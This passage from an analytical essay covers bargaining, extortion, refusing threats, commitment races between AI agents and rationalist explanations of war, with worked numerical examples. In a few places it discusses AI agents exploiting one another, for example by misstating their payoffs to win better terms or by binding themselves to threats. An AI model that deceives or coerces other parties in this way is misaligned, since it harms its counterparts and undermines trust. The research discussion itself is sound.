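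The learning algorithms tested usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even with partners that had trained separately, because that game has only one obvious way to cooperate. In games like the one above, separately trained agents did slightly worse when they shared a standard and much worse when they did not.

In another of their games, two players move around a grid and collect coins, some of which they can collect only together. Collecting these gives the highest total but benefits one player more. A standard that counts inequality as well as the total allows the other player to occasionally take a coin alone. Some agents punished an opponent that was following an impartial standard because they mistook its moves for defection.

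As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave an agent a list of standards it could accept. Before punishing an opponent, the agent checks whether the opponent is merely following a different standard, and if so it picks again from its list. Two such agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common. However, an agent with a longer list ends up following the standard of an opponent that accepts only one. A short list therefore helps an agent against flexible opponents but makes it more likely to fail to coordinate with rigid ones.

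In the experiments, each agent also knew the other's payoffs. In the worked example, agent 1 could gain by claiming to value the resource the same way agent 2 does. Both rules would then recommend an equal split, which is worth 0.707 to agent 1 under its true payoffs. Agent 2 would have reason to suspect a lie even if the claim were true.

### What would have happened otherwise

Two agents that accept the same rule can still disagree about which outcome to bargain from. Suppose Alice and Bob both use the Nash solution, but Alice starts from the outcome in which she presses her button, which leaves her with $9,500 and Bob with nothing. A deal saves them $10,500 in total, which the rule splits equally, so Bob should pay her $4,750. By this standard, her demand for $1,000 is generous. Bob starts from the outcome in which she leaves him alone, so there is nothing to bargain over and any payment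 is too much. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the same two answers.

Baumann's definitions in *Factors of extortion scenarios* all depend on a starting point of this kind, which he calls the default option. In positive-sum trade, both agents change their behaviour so that each is better off than under the default. In extortion, one agent threatens to make the other worse off than under the default unless it gets something. Retaliation also harms both agents, but only in response to an uncooperative or harmful act. He suggests the default could be what an agent would have done if it were only maximising its own utility, but he leaves the question open.

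One difficulty is that doing nothing is not always the default. A commenter on the forum post *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* imagined someone who will rescue a drowning child only if paid $1,000. This seems like blackmail because people expect a bystander to help. When firefighters strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public, because they disagree about what the city and the firefighters owe each other.

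The default can also depend on motives that the other side can't see. Suppose Alice's factory pollutes Bob's river, and she offers to close it for $1,000. The offer is a trade if she would have run the factory anyway, but extortion if she built it so that Bob would pay her to close it. Bob sees the same factory and the same offer in both cases. He could ask whether he would be better off if everyone knew that he never paid, but he can't answer that without working out why she built the factory.

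Baumann thinks people condemn extortion and accept proportionate retaliation mainly for practical reasons: extortion harms most agents, while retaliation can sustain cooperation. In his example, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if a pure egoist would not help by default, but most people benefit from the law and so regard it as legitimate. Two AI systems could both judge a punishment by whether most agents benefit from it and still disagree about who benefits.

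### Extortion, brinkmanship and the audience

In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong distinguishes two kinds of threat by how other agents would react if the threatener carried them out. An extortionist threatens to hurt the target, while a brinkman threatens to wreck a deal that both sides want unless the terms improve.

Suppose Alice faces twenty targets like Bob. If one refuses, she can spend $500 to press her button, which might frighten the other nineteen into paying her $19,000 in all. She may even want one target to refuse. But if she wrecks a deal with one of twenty trading partners to get better terms, the other nineteen learn that she is a bad partner and offer her fewer and worse deals. Armstrong concludes that brinkmanship is easier to resist than extortion, because the threatener gains nothing from a reputation for wrecking deals.

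The advantage shifts to the target when one target faces many extortionists, as when a government deals with terrorists. The target then has a strong reason to refuse, because giving in would encourage the other extortionists, while no extortionist has other targets to impress. When there are many targets and many extortionists, Armstrong expects several fairly stable outcomes and finds it hard to predict which will occur.

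A commenter objected that a giant retailer can get very low prices from its suppliers by threatening to buy elsewhere. Armstrong replied that a small supplier with only one possible buyer would go out of business without that buyer, so he would call this extortion. His distinction therefore depends on whether the other side can walk away. He thinks the distinction disappears between two superpowers, like those of the Cold War, that can't leave or ignore each other and have no audience of comparable power. Kokotajlo's two AIs may be in the same position.

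Armstrong thinks a broad consensus on fairness will probably emerge as a kind of average of different agents' judgements. An agent could then push for better terms as long as its audience didn't find this excessive, and its partners would have reason not to be too strict. Such a consensus is plausible among agents that deal with many others and can adjust their standards, but it offers less protection to agents that fixed their standards before they met.

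Today's language models share some habits. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied negotiations between language models over shared resources and found that the negotiators asked for equal amounts in 12.5 per cent of rounds, with rates from 10.7 to 15.9 per cent across the three models compared. Nearly half of these rounds fell short of the best available outcome, because the negotiators had different needs and could have done better together with unequal amounts. A common habit of splitting equally could prevent some fights while causing some waste, but agents would still have to agree on what to make equal. In the worked example, an equal split of the resource gives payoffs of 0.707 and 0.5, which satisfies neither rule.

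Further training might also weaken these habits. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) cites Bhattacharya and colleagues, who traced language models' fairness in bargaining to their initial training on text rather than to any explicit safeguard. It also cites earlier work by Lewis and colleagues as evidence that further training to maximise reward destroys the balance between negotiators. If so, companies that train their negotiators to win might undo the convergence that Armstrong expects.

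### Punishment by mistake

Agents that agree completely about fairness can still fight if they misread each other's actions. Suppose Alice and Bob each strike back once in the next round whenever they see the other strike, and otherwise keep the peace. The table shows what happens after a single mistake.

| Round | Alice | Bob | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the peace | Keeps the peace | Bob mistakes an accident for an attack |
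| 2 | Keeps the peace | Strikes | Bob punishes the supposed attack |
| 3 | Strikes | Keeps the peace | Alice punishes what looks to her like an unprovoked attack |
| 4 | Keeps the peace | Strikes | Bob punishes Alice's strike |

The reprisals continue until someone makes another mistake. If Alice fails to notice Bob's strike in round 4, peace returns. If Bob instead thinks Alice also struck in round 4, both strike in every round from then on. When each agent misreads the other in a small, fixed share of rounds, each strikes in half of all rounds in the long run, and rarer mistakes only delay this.

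If Alice had struck by accident, she could recognise her error and accept Bob's reprisal without responding. But here the error was Bob's, and neither of them knows about it.

Forgiveness can end the sequence. Suppose each agent ignores a strike it has seen with probability g. One false alarm then leads to (1 − g)/g reprisals on average, if nobody makes another mistake. But forgiveness makes real attacks more attractive. If each reprisal costs its victim $2,000 and an attacker accepts its punishment without striking again, the average penalty for an attack is $2,000 × (1 − g). The table shows how much the agents can forgive before attacks become profitable.

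| Gain from an attack | Highest affordable forgiveness | Average reprisals per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | 80% | 0.25 |
| $1,000 | 50% | 1 |
| $1,800 | 10% | 9 |

A harsher penalty lets agents forgive more often. If an attack is worth $1,800, a $3,600 penalty lets them forgive half the time, so a false alarm leads to one reprisal on average, which does $3,600 of damage. The nine reprisals under the $2,000 penalty do $18,000 of damage. The harsher policy is better here as long as both agents can survive a single reprisal.

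A "grim trigger", which punishes one offence forever, does not allow such adjustments. If two agents follow this policy and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of raising a false alarm in any round, their peace has about a 14 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 rounds.

Language models show similar patterns when they bargain, although they escalate by raising their demands instead of doing harm. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), conflict escalated in every negotiation that broke down but in only 2.7 per cent of those that ended in agreement. Some negotiations recovered from confrontation when the agents acknowledged each other's points and moved their demands closer together. These are correlations, so incompatible demands may have caused both the escalation and the breakdown.

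### Sacred values and the wish to punish

Most of the agents described so far would accept a good enough deal, even after a bitter exchange of reprisals. The February 2026 essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers people who might refuse one. It defines ideological fanaticism as combining absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence.

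Fanatics often hold sacred values, which they refuse to trade for anything else. If two sides each consider control of the same holy site sacred, no division of it is acceptable to both. In the worked example, a payment worth a few per cent of the resource could settle the dispute. But if each agent considered anything less than the whole resource worthless, neither would gain from a division. A lottery for the whole resource might still help, unless the agents also refused to gamble with it.

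The essay also suggests that people believe fanatics' threats more readily than their promises. Someone who hates you may well carry out a threat to kill you, but you have less reason to trust their promise to spare you. Fanatics therefore make effective threats but are poor partners in a peace agreement. How fanaticism affects commitment races is unclear, according to the essay.

The same researchers surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries about extreme punishment. They kept the 1,084 who passed two attention checks and further tests of honesty and consistency. To count as "consistent and concerning", a participant had to agree with one of the statements in the table, say that the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and say that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this.

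| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell doesn't exist, we should create it to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Agreement with the statement about hell was modestly correlated with sadism (0.25) and with several measures of fanaticism (0.26 to 0.37).

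The percentages are rough because the participants came from online panels that didn't represent their countries, and many answered inconsistently. Only 13 per cent of the Pakistani sample met the criteria for inclusion. In that sample, 51 per cent agreed with the statement about hell, but only 10.5 per cent also gave the other two answers. A stricter selection of 748 participants gave similar but somewhat less punitive results. People may also answer such abstract questions without meaning to act on their answers.

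The survey studied people, so it cannot show how AI systems would behave. It is relevant mainly because people will decide what those systems pursue. The essay argues that an AI faithfully serving a fanatic could carry out the fanatic's wishes on a vast scale. But participants weren't asked what they would give up to see someone punished, so the survey can't show how many would accept losses from a conflict to make that happen.

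Bob's counterthreat would be credible if he did value punishing Alice for its own sake, and at more than the $1,000 it costs him. He would then press his button after she harmed him, without having to bind himself first. But if he valued punishing her at more than $3,000, she could not buy him off, because his net gain from pressing would exceed $2,000, the most she would pay to avoid losing that amount. She could not buy him off even if he had accused her by mistake.

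## Refusing threats, and the threatener's matching policy

Bob may be able to deter Alice's threats without a desire for revenge or a button of his own, if she can tell in advance that threatening him would gain her nothing. If she reads his policy before deciding whether to commit herself to a threat, and sees that he would refuse whatever happened, she doesn't threaten him, and he never suffers the consequences of refusing. On this view, agents that predict one another well should face fewer threats than people do.

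### Refusing when the threat has already come

The policy looks less attractive if Alice threatens Bob anyway. Causal decision theory recommends whichever act has the best effects from now on. Once Alice has bound herself, yielding costs Bob $1,000 and refusing costs him $10,000, so the theory recommends yielding. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) points out that an agent who follows this theory would gain by adopting a policy of refusing blackmail, but would also gain by dropping the policy once the blackmail arrived. The policy would therefore not deter a blackmailer who foresees this. Pruss then explored a model in which making a commitment changes the agent's utility function.

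An updateless agent needs no such change, because it judges an act as part of a policy chosen in advance. Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) explains the idea with a bet on a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, someone asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the agent receives $1,000, but only if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after the coin lands heads. An agent that considers only what it can still gain will refuse at that point, because paying only loses $100.

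Suppose Alice predicts Bob correctly 95 per cent of the time and threatens him only if she expects him to yield. Before Alice decides whether to threaten him, a policy of refusing costs Bob $500 on average, since she wrongly threatens him one time in twenty, and a policy of yielding costs him $950. An updateless Bob therefore refuses even after she has threatened him. But by the same reasoning, he yields to a poor predictor. If Alice is wrong one time in five, refusing costs $2,000 on average and yielding costs $800.

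Bob may have reason to refuse a threat even after it has arrived. Alice may predict Bob by running a detailed simulation of him, so a Bob who faces a threat can't be sure that he is the real one. If he is the simulation, his refusal persuades Alice not to threaten the real Bob.

Updateless reasoning may restrain threateners too. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers an agent that might have been either threatener or target, and that believes other agents' decisions are strongly correlated with its own. If both roles are equally likely, the payments cancel out, because the agent is as likely to receive $1,000 as to pay it. But each executed threat still destroys $10,500, an average loss to the agent of $5,250 over the two roles. If targets ever refuse, such an agent therefore does better under a general policy of making no threats. An agent that always expected to be the stronger side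 lacks this reason to avoid threats.

An agent that never yields to threats must also distinguish them from other unwelcome conditions. A landlord who evicts tenants for not paying rent does so because he can let the flat to someone else, so a tenant who defies him just loses the flat. Yudkowsky proposed a test in a reply printed in Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims* (2024), a blog post about voters who punish the party they prefer. The test is to consider what the other agent would do if the target were a rock, whose behaviour nothing can influence. Alice wouldn't spend $500 to hurt a rock, so she is making a threat. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the concept is not theoretically solid.

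### Refusing just often enough

Never yielding is a harsh response to someone who makes an unfair demand in good faith. Yudkowsky instead proposes accepting unfair demands some of the time, but too rarely for anyone to gain by making them. In the same reply, he describes the aim as limiting the losses when people honestly disagree about what is fair.

To derive the rule, let F be what the demander would get from a fair outcome, x what it gets if the target accepts its unfair demand, and d what it gets if the target refuses. If the target accepts with probability p, the demander gets px + (1 − p)d on average. This is less than F when

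p < (F − d) / (x − d)

In an ultimatum game over $10 with $5 as the fair share, a demander who asks for $6 gets $6 if the other player accepts and nothing otherwise. The limit on the probability of acceptance is therefore 5/6, which gives the demander $5 on average. The table also gives the limits for larger demands.

| Demand | Accept with probability just under | Responder's average | Responder's payoff from always accepting |
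|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 | $4 |
| $7 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 | $3 |
| $8 | 5/8 (63%) | $1.25 | $2 |
| $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 | $1 |

At these limits every demand earns $5 on average, the same as asking for a fair share. Yudkowsky would set the chance of acceptance slightly below these limits, and further below for larger demands, so that larger demands earn slightly less on average. A responder who refused every unfair demand would deter them equally well but would get nothing whenever someone made one.

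The rule would reduce fighting between the two agents whose fairness standards led them to claim 104.9 per cent of a resource. Agent 1 thinks agent 2 should get 0.618, and agent 2 demands 0.667. Agent 1 would accept this demand just under 93 per cent of the time, so the two would fight in about 7 per cent of cases instead of all of them.

In the chicken table, we can treat mutual swerving, worth 3 to each driver, as the fair outcome. A driver who dares gets 5 if the other swerves and −9 if they crash, so the limit is (3 + 9) / (5 + 9), or 6/7. The other driver could round this down and swerve 85 per cent of the time.

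| Reply to a driver who dares | Daring driver's average payoff | Replying driver's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 5 | 1 |
| Swerve 85% of the time | 2.9 | −0.5 |
| Never swerve | −9 | −9 |

Daring now earns slightly less than the fair 3. If the other driver dares anyway, the partial refuser averages 1.5 less than it would by always swerving, and crashes 15 per cent of the time.

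Whether this risk is worth taking depends on the other drivers. Suppose a share f of them always dare, while the rest foresee the reply and choose whatever suits them best. A driver who always swerves gets 1 against everyone. If the driver instead follows the 85 per cent rule, or never swerves in reply to a dare, those who foresee this agree to swerve, and both get 3. The 85 per cent rule therefore averages 3 − 3.5f, which is better than always swerving if f is below 57 per cent. Never swerving in reply to a dare averages 3 − 12f, which is better than always swerving only if f is below 17 per cent.

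Partial refusal helps Bob much less. Alice has $10,000 if she makes no threat, $11,000 if he yields and $9,500 if he refuses. The limit is 500 / 1,500, so he can yield just under one time in three. This is the same two-thirds refusal rate as in the earlier population example, but for a single target. If she threatens him anyway, he loses about $7,000 on average, compared with $10,000 if he always refuses and $1,000 if he always yields. If pressing the button cost her only $50, he would have to yield less than 5 per cent of the time. The rule lets the target yield often only when the demander would lose a lot from a failed demand compared with what she would gain from a successful one.

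### Where partial refusal can fail

To find the limit, the target has to know the threatener's payoffs, which the threatener has a reason to misstate. A driver who would lose 9 in a crash might claim a loss of 23 and be believed. The other driver would then swerve almost 93 per cent of the time, and daring would earn the first driver almost 4 on average. Supporters of the rule therefore advise refusing outright when the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs.

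Second offers can also make unfair demands profitable. Suppose a player demands $9, expecting the responder to agree to an even split if the first demand fails. If the responder accepts the $9 demand 5/9 of the time, the demander averages $7.22. The formula still works if d is set to the $5 that the demander would get after a refusal, but the limit on the acceptance probability then falls to zero. The responder must either refuse every unfair opening demand or make its refusals final. Final refusals would also rule out new offers prompted by a real change in circumstances.

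Both sides also need to trust the random draw. If the draw comes up "refuse", Bob is as tempted to yield as a target who has sworn never to yield. Alice sees only one result, so she can't tell what rule he was following.

Yudkowsky says in the Astral Codex Ten post that nobody has derived the rule from first principles, even within logical decision theory, the approach he prefers. In that theory, an agent chooses as if it were also settling what others predict it will do. He sets aside cases where the target belongs to a partly exploitable population and the other side is testing it. He also accepts that threats can make sense against agents that are bad at decision theory.

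### Ignoring the target's policy

Bob tries to stop his decision from depending on Alice's, but his refusal protects him only if her decision depends on it. Alice can also stop her decision from depending on his. She might reason that many targets give in to a threat they can't change, and that checking each target's policy first gives targets a reason to refuse. Without looking at Bob's policy, she then binds herself to threaten him and to press the button if he refuses.

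This symmetry is central to Anthony DiGiovanni's argument, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), that we shouldn't be confident rational agents will avoid conflict. He does expect smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing. One is that conflict leaves everyone worse off, so intelligent agents will find something better. DiGiovanni replies that a policy can be the best choice given what an agent knows when it commits, and still lead to an outcome everyone regrets.

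The payoffs in Alice and Bob's game favour Alice. Committing to her threat without looking at Bob's policy is worthwhile if she thinks he has more than a one in three chance of yielding. Refusing is worthwhile for Bob only if he thinks there is less than a 10 per cent chance that she ignored his policy, because he loses everything if he refuses and she did. If he instead yields just under a third of the time, he can accept up to about a 14 per cent chance that she ignored it.

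DiGiovanni notes that a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an unfair one, which makes aggressive demands riskier. He doesn't expect such demands to be the norm, but he thinks possible minds vary so much that some may still judge the risk worth taking.

### When each program can read the other

The same symmetry appears if Alice and Bob each submit a program that can read the other's code. Each program can be fixed, meaning it does the same thing whatever the other's code is, or conditional, meaning it first computes what the other will do.

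| Alice's program | Bob's program | Result | Final wealth (Alice / Bob) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatens only if Bob's program would yield | Always refuses | No threat | $10,000 / $10,000 |
| Always threatens | Yields only if Alice's program would threaten | Bob pays | $11,000 / $9,000 |
| Always threatens | Always refuses | Alice executes the threat | $9,500 / $0 |
| Threatens only if Bob's program would yield | Yields only if Alice's program would threaten | The programs may never halt | Undetermined |

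When one program is fixed and the other conditional, the agent with the fixed program gets the outcome it prefers. The optimistic case assumes that Bob has the fixed program.

If Alice and Bob both use conditional programs, each program runs the other to see what it will do, and the simulations never end. Reasoning about the code instead of running it doesn't determine the outcome, because both "threaten, yield" and "refrain, refuse" are consistent with both programs. These are the two equilibria of the original game.

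A time limit would stop the loop, but the outcome would then depend on what each program does when its time runs out. Suppose Alice's program stops early and threatens by default. Bob's program yields if it has enough time left to detect this. Likewise, if Bob's program stops early and refuses by default, Alice's program doesn't threaten if it has time to detect that. Each side therefore has a reason to set a short limit, and if both limits are too short, Alice threatens and Bob refuses.

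Programs can also end the loop at random. Each one usually simulates the other but has a small chance of skipping the simulation and making a preset choice. Suppose Alice's preset choice is to threaten and Bob's is to refuse. About half of the chains of simulations end with her preset choice, which leads to "threaten, yield", and half end with his, which leads to "refrain, refuse". But each program runs its own chain, so unless they use the same random numbers, Alice's threatens and Bob's refuses in about a quarter of cases.

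Visible code helps in the prisoner's dilemma, as Tennenholtz's programs show, but *Factors of extortion scenarios* finds no equally obvious solution for threats. DiGiovanni explains the difference by separating collective action problems, in which agents agree on a better outcome and only need a way to reach it, from bargaining problems, in which they want different outcomes. He reports that Yudkowsky argues partly by analogy, suspecting that if rational agents can solve a one-off prisoner's dilemma, they can also solve the ultimatum game. DiGiovanni thinks that solving the first kind of problem is little evidence that agents can solve the second.

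### Why updatelessness leaves the choice open

Being updateless may not remove an agent's need to race to commit first. An updateless agent can follow at any time the policy it would have chosen earlier, but Soto argues that which policy it follows depends on its prior, meaning the beliefs it had before it learned about its situation.

Suppose Alice's prior probability that a target will yield is 50 per cent, so a binding threat is worth $250 to her on average. Bob's prior probability that a threatener will ignore his policy of refusing is 5 per cent, so refusing costs him $500 on average, compared with $1,000 for yielding. Alice therefore commits to the threat and Bob commits to refusing, each choosing the best policy under their own prior, and Alice carries out the threat. Because both are updateless, neither changes policy after learning what the other has done.

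Yudkowsky objected in a comment that Soto had made updateless agents sound afraid of information. He said such an agent can learn anything safely, because it reacts to each new fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said the problem is deciding in advance which facts should influence which actions. Bob can avoid disaster by letting Alice's commitment influence him, but then she can exploit him. Ignoring her commitment prevents this, but they may clash. Soto sees no rule for choosing that works for every prior.

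Soto argues that others could still exploit an agent that learned everything first and then decided what to ignore, because that decision would itself depend on what the agent had learned. If the decision did not depend on that information, the agent would be back to relying on its prior.

Some researchers have proposed that an updateless agent should follow the policy its past self would have chosen if that self had been wiser. DiGiovanni agrees that this would prevent some foolish commitments, such as those made by an agent that had never considered another reasonable standard of fairness. But two such agents would still avoid letting their choices depend on each other's demands, so he concludes that they would again be playing a game of chicken with simultaneous moves.

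Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will solve the problem. Becoming more intelligent helps an agent beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. As agents find better ways to coordinate, they may also find better ways to get a larger share. He thinks there is a less than 50 per cent chance that most superintelligences will coordinate easily without falling into commitment races.

Selection over time could favour either updateless agents or agents that keep learning. Soto compares an updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on its initial beliefs. An agent that keeps learning can avoid conflict by making the best reply to whatever others do, so it may survive longer, but others may exploit it until it has little left.

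### What capable agents would have to share

DiGiovanni defines the "Fair Policy" as making a fair demand and refusing unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that even if everyone who makes a fair demand agrees on what is fair, the policy prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it or the rest choose the best reply to it.

If agents have to commit before they can communicate, he thinks the first condition would require them to reason so similarly that one agent's choice of the Fair Policy in effect determines that the others choose it too. Agreeing on a decision theory would not be enough, because two agents could still describe the situation differently, notice different evidence, use different shortcuts in their calculations or have learned to bargain against different opponents. They may also face high-stakes bargaining long before they are capable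 enough for their methods to converge.

The second condition raises the symmetry objection again. A commenter suggested that an agent could read its opponent's source code, see that the opponent would reject a high demand, and ask for less. DiGiovanni answered that this argument works just as well for an agent that has committed to the high demand, since its opponent could read its code and concede.

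Supporters of refusal reply that Bob should get out of the way of a falling boulder, but should not give in to an agent that committed to a threat because it expected people to give in. The timing of Alice's commitment need not matter, since Bob can refuse whenever he learns of it. If most targets are known to refuse, Alice's chance of success falls below one in three and she has no reason to commit.

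This reply is convincing if Alice's decision depended on what targets like Bob would do. If she committed because of a mistaken prior and didn't check, his refusal comes too late to influence her, although it may influence other threateners who hear about it. Bob also has to recognise which boulders were once agents with a choice.

Another defence is that agents that refuse threats well will prosper, so competition or training will favour them. DiGiovanni thinks selection favours policies that others can see, because those can change how others behave. An agent that follows causal decision theory can get this benefit by committing in public. He sees no strong selection for making a fair demand when the other side will commit before seeing the demand and the agent's own beliefs favour asking for more.

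A commenter asked why people should work on these problems if advanced AI systems will be better at solving them. DiGiovanni replied that systems that are good at other problems aren't necessarily good at commitment races, and that the first systems to face one may not have thought about it as carefully as human specialists have. Their designers might also have built in bad commitments before the systems could examine them.

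The case for refusal therefore depends on threateners predicting targets accurately and acting on those predictions. Partial refusal can accommodate modest disagreements about fairness, but only if each side estimates the other's payoffs well. Alice and Bob's game has no equilibrium with executed threats, so critics of refusal must assume that someone there has misjudged the other side, though not that the agents are stupid. In Chicken, by contrast, drivers can crash even when their beliefs about each other are correct.

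## Shifting power and the incentive to strike first

So far, Alice and Bob's power to harm each other has stayed the same between encounters. If one of two agents is about to become much stronger, they may fight even though each judges the other correctly and both know that fighting is wasteful. Political scientists worked out why by studying wars between states.

### Why rational parties fight

War is costly, so there should always be a deal that both sides prefer to it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops rational leaders from finding one. In his example, two parties can divide $100 by agreement or pay $20 each to fight for all of it, with even odds of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose A and B both want a prize worth 1, A would win a war for it with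 probability p, and the war would cost them cA and cB. Both then prefer to war any division that gives A between p − cA and p + cB.

Private information can prevent a deal. If both parties are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, so no split of $100 satisfies both. Sharing what they know may not help, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about how good its forces were. Explaining how it planned to win could have made it harder for Japan to win.

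Uncertainty about the other side's costs can also lead to war. Suppose A has even odds of winning the $100 and would lose $10 by fighting, while B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $40. A makes one demand, and B either accepts it or fights. B would accept a demand for $50 whatever its cost. But A does best by demanding $65, even though B will then fight if its cost is below $15. This gives A about $55.60 on average, with a 37.5 per cent risk of war. B can't lower the risk by announcing that its costs are low, because it would say the same if they were high.

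Another possible obstacle is that the parties can't divide what they are fighting over, such as a throne. Fearon found this less convincing, since the parties could usually add a side payment or draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out building contracts. Powell (2006) went further in *War as a Commitment Problem*, arguing that a war over an indivisible prize is in effect a lottery that destroys part of the prize, so both sides would prefer a lottery with the same odds and no destruction. The difficulty is that the loser may reject the result and fight anyway.

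This is a commitment problem, in which the parties miss a deal that would leave them all better off because at least one cannot bind itself to keep it. Powell thinks such problems explain some wars better than private information does. As Britain grew more certain about Hitler's aims during 1939, it became less willing to satisfy him. In long civil wars, both sides usually know each other's strength and resolve after a few years, yet they keep fighting.

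### A promise that loses its value

Powell shows that several kinds of commitment problem work the same way. A party that is weak now but will soon be stronger has to promise its rival future concessions to avoid a fight, but it will want to break those promises once it is stronger. The rival foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage.

Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war in the first period takes the prize in both. A would win a war with probability 0.7 in the first period but 0.3 in the second.

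| | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Peace, if B gives up the whole first prize and makes the final offer in the second period | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Binding split of both prizes | 1.4 | 0.6 |

A gets 2 × 0.7 − 0.1, or 1.3, by fighting now. If A keeps the peace, B can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, war would be worth only 0.3 − 0.1, or 0.2, to A, so B will offer no more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.2 to A, so A attacks. Both would be better off if B could bind itself to leave A 0.4 in the second period, but B will have no reason to keep that promise when the time comes.

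This result assumes that B makes a final take-it-or-leave-it offer in the second period. If A made it instead, A could get 0.4, because war would then be worth 0.6 to B. Peace could be worth up to 1.4 to A, and it might not attack. Powell's condition identifies the cases where war follows whoever makes the offers. In a two-period game without discounting, it is

(what B can secure by fighting later) − (what B can secure by fighting now) > (total to divide) − (what A and B can secure by fighting now)

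The left side measures the shift in power, and the right side measures what the parties save by not fighting. Here the shift is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and the saving is 2 − 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.2, so war is not certain. If A's chance of winning fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the shift would be 0.4 and the saving would still be 0.2. A would get 1.5 by fighting now and at most 1.3 by waiting, so it would attack.

In this account, A attacks because it fears the terms it would have to accept once B is stronger, not because it expects B to attack later. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

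B can sometimes prevent the attack by limiting its own growth. In the 0.7 and 0.3 example, suppose B holds back so that A's later chance of winning is slightly above 0.4. A then prefers peace even if B makes the final offer, and B gets almost 0.7 in total, compared with 0.5 from war. B could also pay A slightly more than 0.1 in advance, if it had other wealth. Fearon sees a similar logic in the old European practice of compensation, where states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too.

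### When the deal itself shifts power

A concession can itself shift power if it gives the other side something of military value. In 1939, Stalin seems to have wanted some small Finnish islands for the defence of Leningrad. Finland refused to give them to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns thought he would use them to press for more concessions. The two countries went to war, though both had wanted to avoid it.

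Small concessions need not lead to war. In a later model of Fearon's, which Powell discusses, the stronger side keeps asking for a little more territory and the weaker side keeps agreeing. They never fight as long as each gain changes the chance of victory only slightly. War becomes possible when some piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, changes that chance abruptly. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, the chance of victory must jump by at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. If war would destroy 20 per cent, the jump would have to be at least 25 percentage points.

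Power can also shift within one side. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1, and a war with even odds would destroy a fifth of it. Each state as a whole should accept any share above 0.4. But one state's leader personally gets 90 per cent of what the state holds if still in power, and 10 per cent otherwise. The leader has a 50 per cent chance of staying in power after a deal and a 90 per cent chance after a victory. War is then worth about 0.33 to the leader, and a deal is worth half of the state's share. The leader will therefore refuse any share below about 0.66, but the other state would give up at most 0.6.

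Even a successful deterrent can lead to war if it costs so much to maintain that a single war looks cheaper than paying for it forever. Powell cites a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. Eisenhower worried that paying indefinitely for a force able to deter the Soviets could drive the United States to war or to dictatorship.

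### Striking before the other side does

Fearon illustrates another commitment problem with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Neither can credibly promise not to shoot first, and the threat of later retaliation can't enforce the promise because the victim would be dead.

Let pf be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and ps its chance if B does. No division of the prize is safe from attack when pf − ps exceeds cA + cB, the combined cost of war. If each side's cost is 0.1, this happens when whichever side strikes first has more than a 60 per cent chance of winning. Fearon limits the argument to attacks that improve the odds of winning. If attacking only lowers the attacker's cost of war, it narrows the range of acceptable deals but causes no commitment problem.

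Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another shift in power. If A negotiates, it gives B the chance to strike first, which makes B stronger and A weaker.

Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to rule out peace. European leaders in July 1914 seem to have overestimated it, but they did not reason that war would come whatever they agreed. He thinks the advantage more often makes other causes of war worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would keep. For example, with even odds of winning and no first-strike advantage, A would accept any share above 0.4 and B would let it have up to 0.6. If the side that strikes first wins 55 per cent of the time, only shares between 0.45 and 0.55 leave neither side better off attacking.

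A smaller advantage can still cause a war if the two sides distrust each other. Suppose they hold equal shares of the prize, and each has an even chance of winning if both strike at once. The table shows how likely one side must think the other is to attack before striking becomes its better choice.

| First striker's chance of winning | Suspicion above which striking is better |
|---|---|
| 50% | None |
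| 52% | 80% |
| 55% | 50% |
| 58% | 20% |
| 60% | 0% |

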